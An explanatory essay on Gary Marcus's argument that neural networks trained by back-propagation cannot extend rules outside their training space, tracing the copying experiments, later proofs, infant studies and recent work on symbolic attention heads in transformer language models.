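# Gary Marcus's argument that neural networks cannot generalize beyond their training space

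## What Marcus argued in 1998 and 2001

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, argued that the neural networks popular in psychology in the 1990s could handle new inputs built from features that appeared in their training examples, but could not extend a rule to inputs with new features. People easily extend rules this way. For example, someone who learns that 2 goes with 2, 4 with 4 and 6 with 6 will guess that 7 goes with 7. Marcus concluded that the human mind has machinery for symbol manipulation, which means computing with rules that apply to every value a variable can take. He published the argument in a 1998 journal article and a 2001 book. The argument underlies his later criticism of large language models and his doubts about forecasts of imminent human-level AI.

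### Networks, rules and the past tense

These networks consist of simple units and the connections between them. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes the total through a function that maps it to a number between 0 and 1. In a feedforward network, activation flows one way, from input units, which encode the problem, through hidden units to output units, which encode the answer. The weights start at random values. A procedure called back-propagation then compares the network's output with a target, works backwards to estimate how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight a little to reduce it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry credits this procedure with reviving the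 field in the 1980s. Back-propagation could train networks with hidden units, and networks without them cannot compute even a function as simple as "one or the other but not both".

Some psychologists treated such networks as theories of the mind, and a dispute followed over whether the mind uses rules. The English past tense became the test case. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that converted the sounds of a verb stem into the sounds of its past tense. Nobody had programmed a rule into it, yet after training it added -ed to some new verbs and made mistakes that children make, such as "breaked". Rumelhart and McClelland offered it as an alternative to the view that children learn a rule. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that regular verbs require a rule (take the stem, whatever it is, and add -ed), alongside a memory for irregulars such as "sang".

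Pinker and Prince also coined the names for two opposed research programmes. Eliminative connectionism is the view that neural networks explain thought without symbol manipulation, while implementational connectionism is the view that they are the machinery that carries it out. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had much the same contrast in mind that year when they concluded that the usual arguments for connectionism make sense only if it describes how the brain implements a classical symbol system.

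English speakers can form the past tense of a verb that sounds like no other they know, as in "Yeltsin out-Gorbacheved Gorbachev". When Sandeep Prasada and Pinker gave the Rumelhart–McClelland network unusual verbs in 1993, it produced "imin" as the past tense of "smeeb" and "freezled" as the past tense of "frilg". In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) set out to identify exactly which new items such networks would fail on, and why.

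### The training space

Marcus assumed that each input is a list of features that are either on or off. The input space is the set of all possible lists, and the training set contains the lists the network trains on. A feature value is one setting of one feature, such as "the last digit is 1". The training space is the set of all inputs whose feature values each appear in at least one training example.

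In his example, inputs have three features and the training set consists of [101] and [011]. The input [111] is not in the training set, but it lies inside the training space because [101] has a 1 in first place, [011] has a 1 in second place, and both have a 1 in third place. Any input with a 0 in third place lies outside the space. Informally, Marcus called generalization inside the space interpolation and generalization outside it extrapolation. The space is broader than the word "interpolation" suggests, since it includes [111], which is not a weighted sum of [101] and [011]. His definition is stricter than both "out-of-distribution", the present-day term for inputs that differ in kind or frequency from the training data, and the "outliers" of his later writing.

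The boundary of the training space depends on the encoding as well as on the examples. In a localist encoding, each word or person has its own unit, so every new word or person lies outside the training space. In a distributed encoding, a word is a pattern over many shared units, such as units for its sounds, so a new word may fall inside the training space.

Marcus's argument was about what he called universally quantified one-to-one mappings, which are rules that hold for every member of a class and give each input its own output. Examples include copying an input, adding -ed to a verb stem, and giving a child the father's surname, even an unfamiliar one like Bfltspk. A network cannot get these right by sorting a new input into a familiar category, because each new input needs an output that was not correct for any earlier input.

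### The copying experiments

The main experiment used a feedforward network with 10 input units, 10 hidden units and 10 output units. The network had to learn the identity function by reproducing strings of ten binary digits. When Marcus trained it on all 1,024 possible strings, it mastered them. He then trained it only on even numbers, the strings that end in 0, and tested it on odd numbers. The network still put a 0 at the end of its answer, so when given ten ones, it produced nine ones and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers or the order of the examples did not help.

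Guessing 0 for the last digit is statistically sound because that digit is never 1 in the training outputs, and Marcus did not call it a mistake. He argued that people guess differently, and that a theory of human thought has to predict the guesses people make.

A second experiment used a simple recurrent network, a design by the psychologist Jeffrey Elman that processes a sentence one word at a time and is trained to predict the next word. Extra units store a copy of the hidden layer's previous state, which gives the network a short memory. Marcus trained one on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", with one unit per word, and then gave it "a blicket is a ...". People complete this sentence with "blicket", but the network did not activate that word. Depending on its random starting weights, it activated "rose" or "tulip" in some runs and no word strongly in others.

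### Why the last digit stays at 0

The explanation lies in the formula by which back-propagation changes the weight of a connection into an output unit:

weight change = learning rate × (target − output) × output × (1 − output) × activation of the sending unit

The learning rate is a constant that sets the size of the steps. With a learning rate of 0.5, a target of 0, an output of 0.6 and a sending unit with activation 0.5, the weight changes by 0.5 × (−0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.036. If the sending unit has activation 0, the product is 0 and the weight does not change.

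Marcus used the term "training independence" for two facts that follow from this formula. First, if an input unit is always off, the weights leading out of it never change, whatever the other input units do. Second, the formula for one output unit includes that unit's target and activation but no information about other output units, so what one output unit learns does not transfer to the others.

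When the network trains only on even numbers, the last input unit is off in every example, so the weights leading out of it keep their random starting values. The last output unit has a target of 0 in every example. Its output is always above 0, so (target − output) is always negative, and every training step lowers its incoming weights or leaves them unchanged. The output unit next to it has a target of 1 half the time. With the figures above and a target of 1, its weight rises by 0.024. Over many steps that unit learns to follow its own input digit, but this does not train the last unit. When the network is given an odd number, the last input unit switches on and changes the hidden layer's activity through its untrained weights. The last output unit has learned to stay near 0 for the hidden patterns that occurred in training, and no training signal has linked it to the last input.

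Output units are fully independent only in the final layer of weights, however. A hidden unit has no target of its own, so back-propagation calculates its error by adding up the errors of all the output units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of Marcus's later book, includes the formula. The nine output units that learn to copy therefore affect the hidden layer on which the tenth depends. Marcus overstated the independence of output units in 1998, when he wrote as if each were an entirely separate problem.

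Marcus corrected this in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). In the chapter *Relations between Variables*, he grants that output units influence one another through the hidden layer and proposes treating the hidden units as "quasi-input" units. The other outputs may create a useful code there, but the step from that code to the last output unit still depends on that unit's own targets. This reply works for the even numbers because those targets are all 0, and no improvement in the hidden code can supply evidence that the unit should ever turn on. It is incomplete as a general proof because it relies on simulations and an argument about one layer.

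In *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, Tupper and Shahriari (2016) later proved a related result. They complained that "outside the training space" had never been formally defined. The 1998 paper does define the term, but it has no theorem, so the complaint is reasonable in that respect. They considered a learner that must rate two-letter words as good if the letters match (AA) and bad if they differ (AG), and that never sees Y or Z in training. Swapping Y and Z wherever they occur as the second letter leaves the training data unchanged, since the data contain neither. If the learning procedure treats the two letters alike, its result must stay the same too. But the swap turns YY into YZ, so on average over random starting weights the learner must give both words the same rating, which means it cannot have learned the rule.

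This proof covers all of training, including changes to shared hidden weights, and doesn't involve separate outputs, since the network here has only one. In *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) showed that deep feedforward networks trained by gradient descent, the method behind back-propagation, meet the proof's condition when each letter has its own input unit. The conclusion therefore holds despite the flaw in the 1998 reasoning, at least for a closely related task and that encoding.

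Results with other encodings were mixed. Brugiapaglia and colleagues also gave each letter a random code with three of 26 bits switched on, and networks with one to three hidden layers then rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, though imperfectly. Tupper and Shahriari had earlier used random codes of arbitrary bits and a different training method, and their networks rated all four words equally high. Under both schemes, a new letter's code consists mostly of bits already switched on for other letters, so by Marcus's definition the letter usually lies inside the training space. Neither result contradicts him, because he made no general prediction about generalization within that space.

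### Would more data help?

Marcus expected the objection that people have far more experience than a ten-digit network. He argued that more examples of the same kind would change nothing. If the recurrent network were trained on "an X is an X" for 999 words, it would still fail on the thousandth, because that word's unit would have had no relevant training. He deduced this from the formula, without needing to run the network.

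Marcus also tested whether a network could generalize once it had learned what its last unit was for. He first trained a network on identity with all ten digits, odd numbers included, and checked that it had mastered them. Then he taught it string reversal, which turns 11001 into 10011, using only even numbers. It did not extend reversal to odd numbers. In the 2001 book he reported a similar test on a network with a switch that selected between copying four digits and inverting them. The network learned inversion on all 16 strings but copying only on strings that ended in 0, and it failed to copy 1111.

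A training space is therefore relative to a function. The last digit was inside the space for identity but outside it for reversal. Marcus used a puzzle to show that people easily generalize outside the training space. If W X H becomes H X W, and H K X becomes X K H, what does S O C become? Readers answer C O S at once. The letters are familiar, but they are new to this function. No choice of visual features reliably places them inside the training space, because the example letters have only straight strokes, while S, O and C are curved.

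Marcus's evidence about people is weaker than his evidence about networks. He relied on informal testing for adults' answers on the digit task, and adults have reversed things before, which may count as training on reversal. Marcus replied that people will also reverse a row of squiggles that are not letters. Practice with the particular items therefore can't easily explain their success, although practice with reversal in general could still matter.

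### What the argument covers

Marcus limited his claim to feedforward networks, simple recurrent networks and any other model that trains each connection weight independently. The claim concerns what these models can learn, not what they can represent. A network can copy odd numbers if someone sets its weights by hand, but back-propagation will not find those weights from even numbers alone. By contrast, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that networks without hidden units cannot even represent certain functions. Marcus left open how well networks generalize inside the training space, where they sometimes do well and sometimes badly, depending on the function, the number of hidden units and the learning rate.

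He also denied that distributed encodings solve the problem in general. New items often have new features, as when a balance-beam model is given more weights than any training example contained. A distributed output also cannot always represent two answers at once. Suppose units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. To represent both of Penny's children, Arthur and Victoria, a network must turn on all four units, but that same pattern also represents Penny and Mike.

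Marcus's argument exempts networks that implement variables. The exemption invites suspicion because, if every network that succeeds counts as symbol manipulation, no network could refute him. Critics of his drafts had proposed a small network that moves along the string and copies one digit at a time with the same single connection. It handles odd numbers correctly. Marcus answered that it is a symbolic program in another form ("repeat for each bit: copy the bit"). He gave the same answer about a network that represents a whole number by the activation of one unit and passes it on through a connection of weight 1.

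In his defence, Marcus proposed that a network implements a symbolic procedure if it makes the same predictions as the procedure and its intermediate states correspond to the procedure's steps. The sliding network clearly meets this criterion, while an ordinary feedforward network trained on even numbers does not. The criterion is harder to apply to a network whose inner workings nobody designed, a difficulty that became relevant when later network designs were able to copy novel items. Marcus concluded in 1998 that eliminative connectionism had failed so far and that researchers should turn to implementational connectionism.

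### What *The Algebraic Mind* added

The 2001 book dropped the labels "implementational" and "eliminative". In its opening chapter, *Cognitive Architecture*, Marcus explained that people took "implementational" to mean "merely implementational", whereas he thought that finding out how neurons implement symbols would be an enormous advance. Few researchers called themselves eliminative connectionists anyway. His target was the multilayer perceptron, a term he used for both feedforward and simple recurrent networks. He divided symbol manipulation into three hypotheses, each of which could be true or false independently of the others: that the mind represents abstract relations between variables, that it has recursively structured representations (so that "the book on the table" differs from "the table on the book"), and that it distinguishes individuals from kinds. The training-space argument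 concerns the first hypothesis.

In 2001 Marcus distinguished networks that represent each variable with one unit from those that use many, a distinction the 1998 paper had only touched on. With one unit per variable and a suitable linear output, a single weight relates input to output, so training can only choose among rules such as "copy" and "double". Such a network extends its rule to any number because it cannot represent an arbitrary list of exceptions. With many units per variable, a network can learn either rules or arbitrary associations, and back-propagation does not favor rules. Marcus therefore rejected both the claim that these networks cannot represent rules and the claim that they always contain hidden ones.

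In the book, Marcus also presented better evidence about people. He and his colleagues had played seven-month-old infants two minutes of three-word "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and then new sentences made entirely of new words. The infants looked longer when the new sentences broke the pattern. Within a year, researchers had proposed at least nine models of the result, most of them neural networks. Marcus found that the models that captured the infants' generalization contained an operation that applies to every word alike. In a model by Mark Seidenberg and Elman, for example, the operation was in the external teacher, which checked whether two syllables were the same.

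Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes had built a recurrent network that was harder to dismiss. It froze some of its weights during testing and reproduced the original finding without using a rule. Marcus and Shoba Bandi Rao worked out a case in which the model should favour the wrong pattern, tested infants on it, and found that they favoured the other one. This is a stronger reply than reclassifying the model as symbolic, because it shows that one of the model's predictions failed.

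Marcus also compared 21 network models of the past tense and reached a similar conclusion. Those that mapped sounds directly to sounds tended to blend the regular and irregular patterns. In one of them, by Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman, 6.8 percent of responses were forms like "ated" and under 1 percent were forms like "eated". Preschool children say forms like "eated" about 4 percent of the time and forms like "ated" under 1 percent. The models that did better had a separate route for regular verbs or used an outside device to add -ed. Mary Hare, Elman and Kim Daugherty presented one such model as an alternative to rules, but it contained six ready-made connections that carried the verb stem straight to the output stage. Marcus and Justin Halberda found that the model generalized just as well without its hidden layer but produced far more blends without the stage that received the copied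 stem.

Elman had answered the 1998 argument by showing that his recurrent network could generalize at least one function. Marcus replied that this function was not one-to-one and that the test stayed inside the training space, so it did not bear on his claim. He proposed that the brain contains something like a computer's registers, which are stores that can hold any value, together with basic operations such as "copy" and "compare" that work on whatever a register holds. He called the idea of built-in operations a hunch, and he had no account of how the brain learns to combine them. He also did not claim to have proved that the mind manipulates symbols. He wrote in the opening chapter that he could show at most that the alternatives proposed so far were inadequate, and could not rule out those that nobody had yet proposed.

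## Whether the limit applies to all neural networks

Marcus's argument covered networks that train each connection weight independently. Critics in the 1990s replied that even these networks could generalize further than he claimed if old and new items shared enough features. Later designs, most notably the transformer used in current language models, do not train each weight independently. Some of them extend rules to items that never appeared in the relevant role during training. Much of the dispute is now about whether such networks have learned to manipulate symbols, and whether that would vindicate Marcus or refute him.

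### Overlapping features

Marcus and three colleagues published a study of seven-month-old infants in 1999. In the strictest of its three experiments, half of the infants first heard AAB sequences such as "de de li", and the other half heard ABB sequences such as "de li li". All of them then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "ba ba po". Both patterns contain a doubled syllable, so an infant who noticed only the doubling could not tell them apart. The new syllables varied only in phonetic features that had stayed constant during training, such as voicing, which distinguishes "b" from "p". A network with one unit per phonetic feature would have learned nothing about those differences. The infants nevertheless listened longer to the pattern they had not heard before, and Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants extract algebra-like rules.

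James McClelland, who had co-designed the 1986 past-tense network, and David Plaut disagreed. They accepted that a network generalizes to a new item only if the item activates some of the units whose weights changed in training. But they argued that the raw input need not contain this overlap, because a network can learn internal codes that represent different inputs similarly, and infants hear a lot of speech from which to learn such codes. They suggested several ways in which overlap might have arisen in the experiment. If syllables differ in loudness, for example, an AAB sequence might be loud–loud–soft in both phases. The infants might instead encode each syllable as louder or softer than the one before. Or they might perceive each syllable as the same as the one before or different from it. AAB then becomes "same, different" and ABB becomes "different, same", whatever the syllables are,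 so ordinary statistical learning can distinguish the two patterns.

Marcus replied that he had made almost the same point about overlap in 1998 but drew the opposite conclusion, since people often generalize to items that do not overlap with earlier ones. He had also raised two objections in 1998 to explaining generalization by overlap. He argued that some features will always be new, however rich the encoding. He also argued that if a modeller chooses an encoding in which new items overlap with old ones in just the right way, the generalization comes from the encoding, which still has to be explained.

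The second objection is strong against the proposal about sameness. A perceptual system that can mark any two syllables as same or different already applies one operation to every syllable, much like the "compare" operation that Marcus later proposed as a basic part of the mind. The objection does not apply to the proposal about loudness, which requires no abstraction. Only better-controlled recordings could rule that proposal out. McClelland and Plaut also fairly pointed out that a rule learner needs information about sameness. The experiment alone therefore could not show whether infants learn rules or statistics about repetition.

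Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, tested whether a network can learn to detect sameness from a code that contains no hint of it. They agreed with Marcus, and for the same reason, about codes in which each input unit stands for one item or one on-off property. They instead represented each item with ten random numbers, so every item used every input unit. They trained a feedforward network with one hidden layer to classify two items as same or different. After more than 1,000 training examples, it was almost always right about items it had never seen.

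Geiger and colleagues also wrote down a set of weights that solves the task. For each of the ten numbers, one hidden unit subtracts the second item's number from the first item's, and another does the reverse. Each unit outputs 0 if its result is negative. If the items are identical, all the hidden units output 0, and if they differ, at least one does not. These weights work for any numbers, including ones that never occurred in training.

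The result weakens the objection that the code explains the network's success, because random numbers contain no information about sameness. But the code does ensure that old and new items use the same units and similar ranges of values. Marcus had already exempted from his argument networks in which a single unit holds the value of a variable, and each of the ten inputs resembles such a unit. Geiger and colleagues therefore showed that back-propagation can find a general comparison when the input format permits one, but not that it can do so with one unit per item.

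Geiger and colleagues' networks had more trouble with sequences. The researchers trained a recurrent network on all 380 ABA sequences that can be made from 20 items, then gave it an item from a new vocabulary and had it continue the sequence. A standard network selects its answer from a fixed set of output units, so it would never produce a new item. Their network instead produced a list of numbers, and they counted the item nearest to that list as its answer. It learned the pattern, but only after tens of thousands of training examples.

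### Shared weights and attention

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts, and this vector is the same wherever the token occurs. The transformer applies the same weights at every position and moves information between positions with components called attention heads. At each position, a head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. For each earlier position, the head multiplies the numbers in the current position's query by the corresponding numbers in the earlier position's key and adds up the products. The higher the total, the more of the earlier position's value the head brings to the current one.

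In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied a type of head called an induction head, which can continue a pattern by copying. Marcus's sentence "a blicket is a ..." shows how it works, if "blicket" is a single token:

1. A head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before. The position of "blicket" now carries the information that "a" preceded it.
2. At the final "a", the induction head forms a query that matches positions preceded by "a".
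3. The key at "blicket" fits this query, so the head attends to that position.
4. The head copies information about "blicket" to the final position, which raises the score of "blicket" as the next token.

The transformer can learn matching and copying from sentences about roses and tulips, and then apply the same weights to the vector for "blicket". Because no step requires a weight specific to "blicket", the transformer avoids the training independence that made Marcus's recurrent network fail.

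This escape is limited because the vectors also come from training. If a token never occurs in training, no example shapes its vector, and training pushes the network to rate it as an unlikely next word. The mechanism therefore explains how a transformer copies a familiar token in a new role, but does not guarantee that it can copy a token that was absent from training.

Tupper and Shahriari's proof also does not apply to the transformer, because the transformer uses the same table of vectors for both letter positions. The proof requires a learner for which swapping two letters in the second position only changes their labels. With a shared table, the swap also turns a pair of identical vectors into a pair of different ones.

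Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined how trained language models solve a version of the infants' task. A prompt contained two complete triples of arbitrary tokens and a third without its last token, such as "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe". The correct last token is "ks". Meta's Llama-3.1 70B solved 95 percent of these problems. With ten complete triples instead of two, nine of the 13 models tested were nearly perfect. The other four were versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, an older and smaller model.

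Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head at work. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last token of each triple with the tokens before it and mark it as an A or a B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use these marks to predict whether an A or a B should come next. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that fills that role in the unfinished triple and copy it.

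To test this account, the researchers transplanted activity between two prompts that used the same tokens. One followed the ABA pattern and ended in "ks ixe", and the other followed the ABB pattern and ended in "ixe ks", so the right answer to both was "ks". The researchers took the output of the early heads at the end of each complete triple in the ABB prompt and inserted it into the ABA prompt. The last token of each triple was the same in both prompts, so if the heads carried only the token's identity, the answer would have stayed "ks". If they carried its role, the model would apply ABB to "ks ixe" and answer "ixe". The model's preference shifted towards "ixe", although that was the wrong answer to both original prompts.

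The model also relied on these heads to answer correctly. When Yang and colleagues switched off the most important ones, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, but they had to switch off almost all the other heads to get the same effect. The heads did not separate roles from tokens perfectly, since their outputs kept some information about the particular tokens. Even so, a simple classifier trained to identify the rule from these outputs was over 98 percent accurate on completely different tokens.

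The same three stages appeared in letter-string and word analogies. In the word analogies, however, different relations often depended on different attention heads, so the evidence that the models have a general mechanism for variables is weaker there than for the ABA and ABB patterns.

### Data or design?

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems, using the design of the smallest GPT-2. They then swapped the network's internal codes for roles A and B and measured how often the answer changed to the one the opposite rule would give, which they called the flip rate.

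The flip rate rose with the variety of the training data. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, it rose from near 0 after training on 200 different prompts to 100 percent after training on 100,000. With plenty of prompts, it was 5 percent for a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100 percent for 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate for 100 tokens from 5 to 95 percent. GPT-2 had done poorly on the task in Yang and colleagues' tests, probably more because of its training data than its design. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, likewise found that a model with only two layers can learn an abstract template. But data may not be the only factor. In *Emergent Analogy in Transformers* (2026), the ability to draw analogies also depended on model size and training choices.

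One of Li and Webb's tests closely resembles Marcus's example of even and odd numbers. During training, half of the tokens occurred only in role A and half only in role B. The researchers then swapped the roles for the test. If each token had its own unit at each position, the test prompts would lie outside the training space. Networks trained with 100 tokens failed, but networks trained with a large vocabulary passed, although Marcus had argued that more words would not help. The difference is that Li and Webb's networks used the same vector for a token in every role, and each test token had already occurred in training in the other role.

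Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for manipulating symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90 percent or higher. Even a multilayer perceptron without attention reached 100 percent, though it needed about twice as many training steps. They concluded that symbolic mechanisms develop because of varied data, not architecture. That conclusion does not extend to Marcus's networks, because every network Li and Webb tested, including the perceptron, looked up its tokens in a shared table of vectors, so they did not test whether a network could do without a shared code.

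### Rules alongside exceptions

Pinker and Prince thought verbs require both a rule and a memory. Whether one network can provide both is a separate question from whether it can generalize outside its training space. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied the first question in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most inputs, a hidden rule determines the label by multiplying each number by a fixed weight, adding up the products and taking the sign of the total. The remaining inputs are "facts", whose labels are random. The training data do not mark which inputs are facts. The learner must apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce the labels of the facts.

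A network without hidden units cannot do both well. If it learns the rule perfectly, it gets the facts right only half the time, because their labels have nothing to do with the rule. Larger models can do better. Farné and colleagues analysed kernel regression, which labels an input according to its similarity to each training example and is equivalent to an infinitely wide network with a fixed random first layer. Let r be the similarity of two inputs, which is 1 for an input compared with itself and close to 0 for two different random inputs. A simple kernel then has the form

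K(r) = a × r + b × r²

where a and b are constants. With 10,000 numbers per input, r for two different inputs is typically about 0.01, so r² is about 0.0001. The second term almost vanishes for new inputs but is large for an input that the model has stored. The model can therefore use it to memorize individual labels without disturbing its other answers, while the first term carries the rule to new inputs.

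In one case, 10 percent of the examples were facts and there were about 2.2 examples for each number in an input. The best possible learner would mislabel 20.1 percent of new inputs, and fewer with more data. One kernel model's error was as low as 20.3 percent, and with some settings the model kept the error low while reproducing the random labels almost perfectly.

This undercuts the idea that rules and exceptions must have separate systems, although the kernel does use a different term for each. Irregular verbs also have more structure than random labels, since many resemble one another, as "sing" and "ring" do. The result doesn't affect Marcus's argument about the training space, because the rule here sorts inputs into two classes instead of giving each its own output, and the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

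### Do learned symbols count for or against Marcus?

In 2019 the blogger nostalgebraist argued that Marcus should have welcomed the transformer. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus had written that a network can manipulate symbols without appearing to, and had called for networks with more built-in structure than the multilayer perceptron. Newer designs had more structure, and GPT-2 wrote fluent, grammatical prose. Yet that year Marcus criticized deep learning for lacking a direct way to build a sentence's meaning from its parts. Nostalgebraist thought Marcus had forgotten his book's point that the way could be indirect. Either GPT-2 could build meaning from parts or fluent writing did not require that ability, and either would be an important discovery about language.

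About a year later, nostalgebraist withdrew part of the argument. Research by OpenAI in 2020 had made it more plausible that an older kind of recurrent network could match GPT-2 with enough data and computing power. It had also shown that transformers work well on images and mathematics, so their structure no longer seemed specially suited to language. He also admitted that he had exaggerated how closely the transformer resembled the networks Marcus wanted, which would have a lot of human knowledge deliberately built in. He still thought GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language. Li and Webb's results support the retraction, since their networks hardly needed the transformer's special features.

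Marcus's claim about multilayer perceptrons with one unit per item still holds. Geiger and colleagues derived it again, and the networks that succeeded in these experiments all used a shared code for old and new items.

The transplant experiments give some support to Marcus's claim that people need symbol manipulation to generalize as they do. They found, at least approximately, the intermediate states that his 1998 criterion for a symbolic network requires. Yang and colleagues wrote that their results can be seen as a vindication of the view that human cognitive abilities require symbol processing of some form. Geiger and colleagues consider it increasingly a matter of terminology whether a successful network is "really" symbolic. But a network can solve new problems without meeting Marcus's criterion, so his claim is not true by definition. Li and Webb's networks with 100 tokens at first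 solved new problems with a flip rate of only 5 percent, which suggests that they relied on statistics about tokens. They developed symbolic mechanisms only after much longer training.

The findings most strongly challenge Marcus's claim about where the machinery for processing symbols comes from. In 1998 he held that it must be innate and that back-propagation could never bootstrap it. A transformer designed by hand to process symbols would not contradict him. Smolensky et al. (2025) described such designs in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* and noted that their work concerns what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. But the roles A and B in Llama and in Li and Webb's networks developed through training.

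Marcus could reply that the designers had built in part of the solution. Li and Webb's perceptron had a shared table of vectors and connections that carry each layer's input forward alongside its output. These connections run from the last token to where the network reads out its answer, which makes that token easier to copy. Marcus had made a similar point in 2001 about the ready-made connections in the past-tense model by Hare, Elman and Daugherty. The reply is partly convincing, but it supports only a weak form of innateness, because the built-in parts are general-purpose and the network still had to learn to infer the rule from an example and to copy the other token when the rule required it.

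How infants acquire the ability is still an open question. Li and Webb trained most of their networks on two to five million prompts, while the infants heard two minutes of syllables after seven months of ordinary life. The infants might have learned the mechanism for it in those months, as McClelland and Plaut thought possible, or been born with it.

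## What the claim means for language models, and what tests show

Marcus has applied his 1998 argument to each later generation of neural networks, including language models, but he has stated it more and more loosely. His claim was originally about inputs with feature values that never occurred in training, and later about unusual inputs. Language models rarely receive inputs of the first kind, so most tests of them bear only on the looser claim.

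### How the wording changed

In *Deep Learning* (2018), an essay on ten limits of neural networks at the time, Marcus repeated his 1998 distinction between interpolation and extrapolation, which he described as going beyond "a space of known training examples". He did not define the space again, and he added that networks need test data similar to their training data. Some of his evidence would not have counted as extrapolation by his 1998 definition. For example, when Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages that 16 question-answering networks read, the networks' mean accuracy fell from 75 to 36 percent. One such sentence was about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in a fictional "Champ Bowl". A network could have trained on every word in that sentence and still answer wrongly because of how the words were combined.

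Five years later, Marcus discussed multiplication in *"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM* (2023). MathGLM, a language model trained on 50 million arithmetic problems, got 85 percent of five-digit multiplications right, but its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Marcus wrote that the training space is "less densely covered" for the bigger problems. Under his 1998 definition, an input is either inside the training space or outside it, so density makes no difference.

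Marcus gave the loosest version of the claim in his newsletter, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*. He wrote that current machine learning is "lousy at outliers" and fails when things are "far enough from the space of trained examples". He equated this with what other researchers call distribution shift. His main example was a car crash involving an overturned double trailer, which a driving system might not recognize if it had trained on few pictures of one.

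Marcus still attributed the problem to the "localism" of how networks learn, but his 1998 explanation applies only to units that stay off throughout training. An unusual combination of familiar features switches on units whose weights have all been trained, so the 1998 explanation gives no reason to expect failure in that case. The claim about outliers therefore needs separate evidence.

### Three meanings of "outside"

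Suppose again that a network trains on [101] and [011]. Whether [111] lies outside its training data depends on the definition:

- By Marcus's 1998 definition, [111] is inside, because each of its feature values occurs in at least one example.
- By a geometric definition, an input is outside if it is not a weighted average of training examples. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. Here it is the line of points [t, 1 − t, 1], with t between 0 and 1. [111] is not on that line, so it is outside.
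- By a statistical definition, an input is outside if the process that produced the training data would rarely or never produce it. If that process switches the first two features on and off independently, half the time each, [111] is as likely as [101]. If it always switches on exactly one of the two, [111] never occurs. Both processes could have produced the two examples, so the examples alone cannot settle the matter.

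Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun used the geometric definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). They drew on a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball with d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull of the examples unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2) ÷ d of them. With 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion examples, and even a small picture has far more than 100 pixels. They also found that test images in standard collections almost never fall inside the hull of the training images. Networks classify those images well, so being outside the hull does not predict failure.

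This is a good reply to anyone who explains the success of neural networks as geometric interpolation, but it does not answer Marcus's 1998 argument. When inputs are made of ones and zeros, every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training examples, because each input is a corner of a cube and no corner is an average of other corners. Marcus's definition separates new inputs whose feature values all appeared in training from those with a feature value that did not.

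Marcus's later usage is closest to the statistical definition, and "far enough" is hard to test. A fair test needs known training data, along with a measure of distance and a cutoff chosen in advance. Otherwise, a critic can call every failure far from the training data and every success near it. AI companies do not publish the full training data of their leading models, so outsiders can usually run such a test only on models they train themselves.

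### New words from old pieces

Instead of having a separate unit for each word, a language model uses a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens. The tokenizer splits an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces, down to single characters if necessary, so "Outgorbacheved" becomes a string of tokens that all occurred in training. If a feature value is the presence of a particular token, almost any text a person might type lies inside the training space as defined in 1998. Marcus's "blicket" is not new to a language model in the way it was to his recurrent network.

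Some exceptions support Marcus. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found tokens that OpenAI's models could not repeat. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. When asked to repeat it, ChatGPT answered "distribute". The name had apparently been common in the text used to build the tokenizer but nearly absent from the text used to train the model, so its vector had received little or no training. The transformer copied other words without trouble, but its failure on this one was very close to the failure Marcus described in 1998. Developers can easily avoid the problem by removing such tokens from the vocabulary.

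### Models with known training data

The 2018 essay relied on an experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni with a set of artificial commands called SCAN, in which "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. Their recurrent networks handled almost all new commands when the researchers split the data into training and test sets at random. But when the training data included "jump" only by itself, and other verbs in all kinds of phrases, the networks got at best about 1 percent of commands like "jump twice" right, even though only the combination of words was new.

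Later models overcame that problem. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reported that a language model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on SCAN, including its longer commands, when given 14 examples and a prompt that broke each command into parts. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on a long series of tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. Its error rate on the "jump" test was less than 1 percent, though it still failed on commands that required longer outputs than any in its training.

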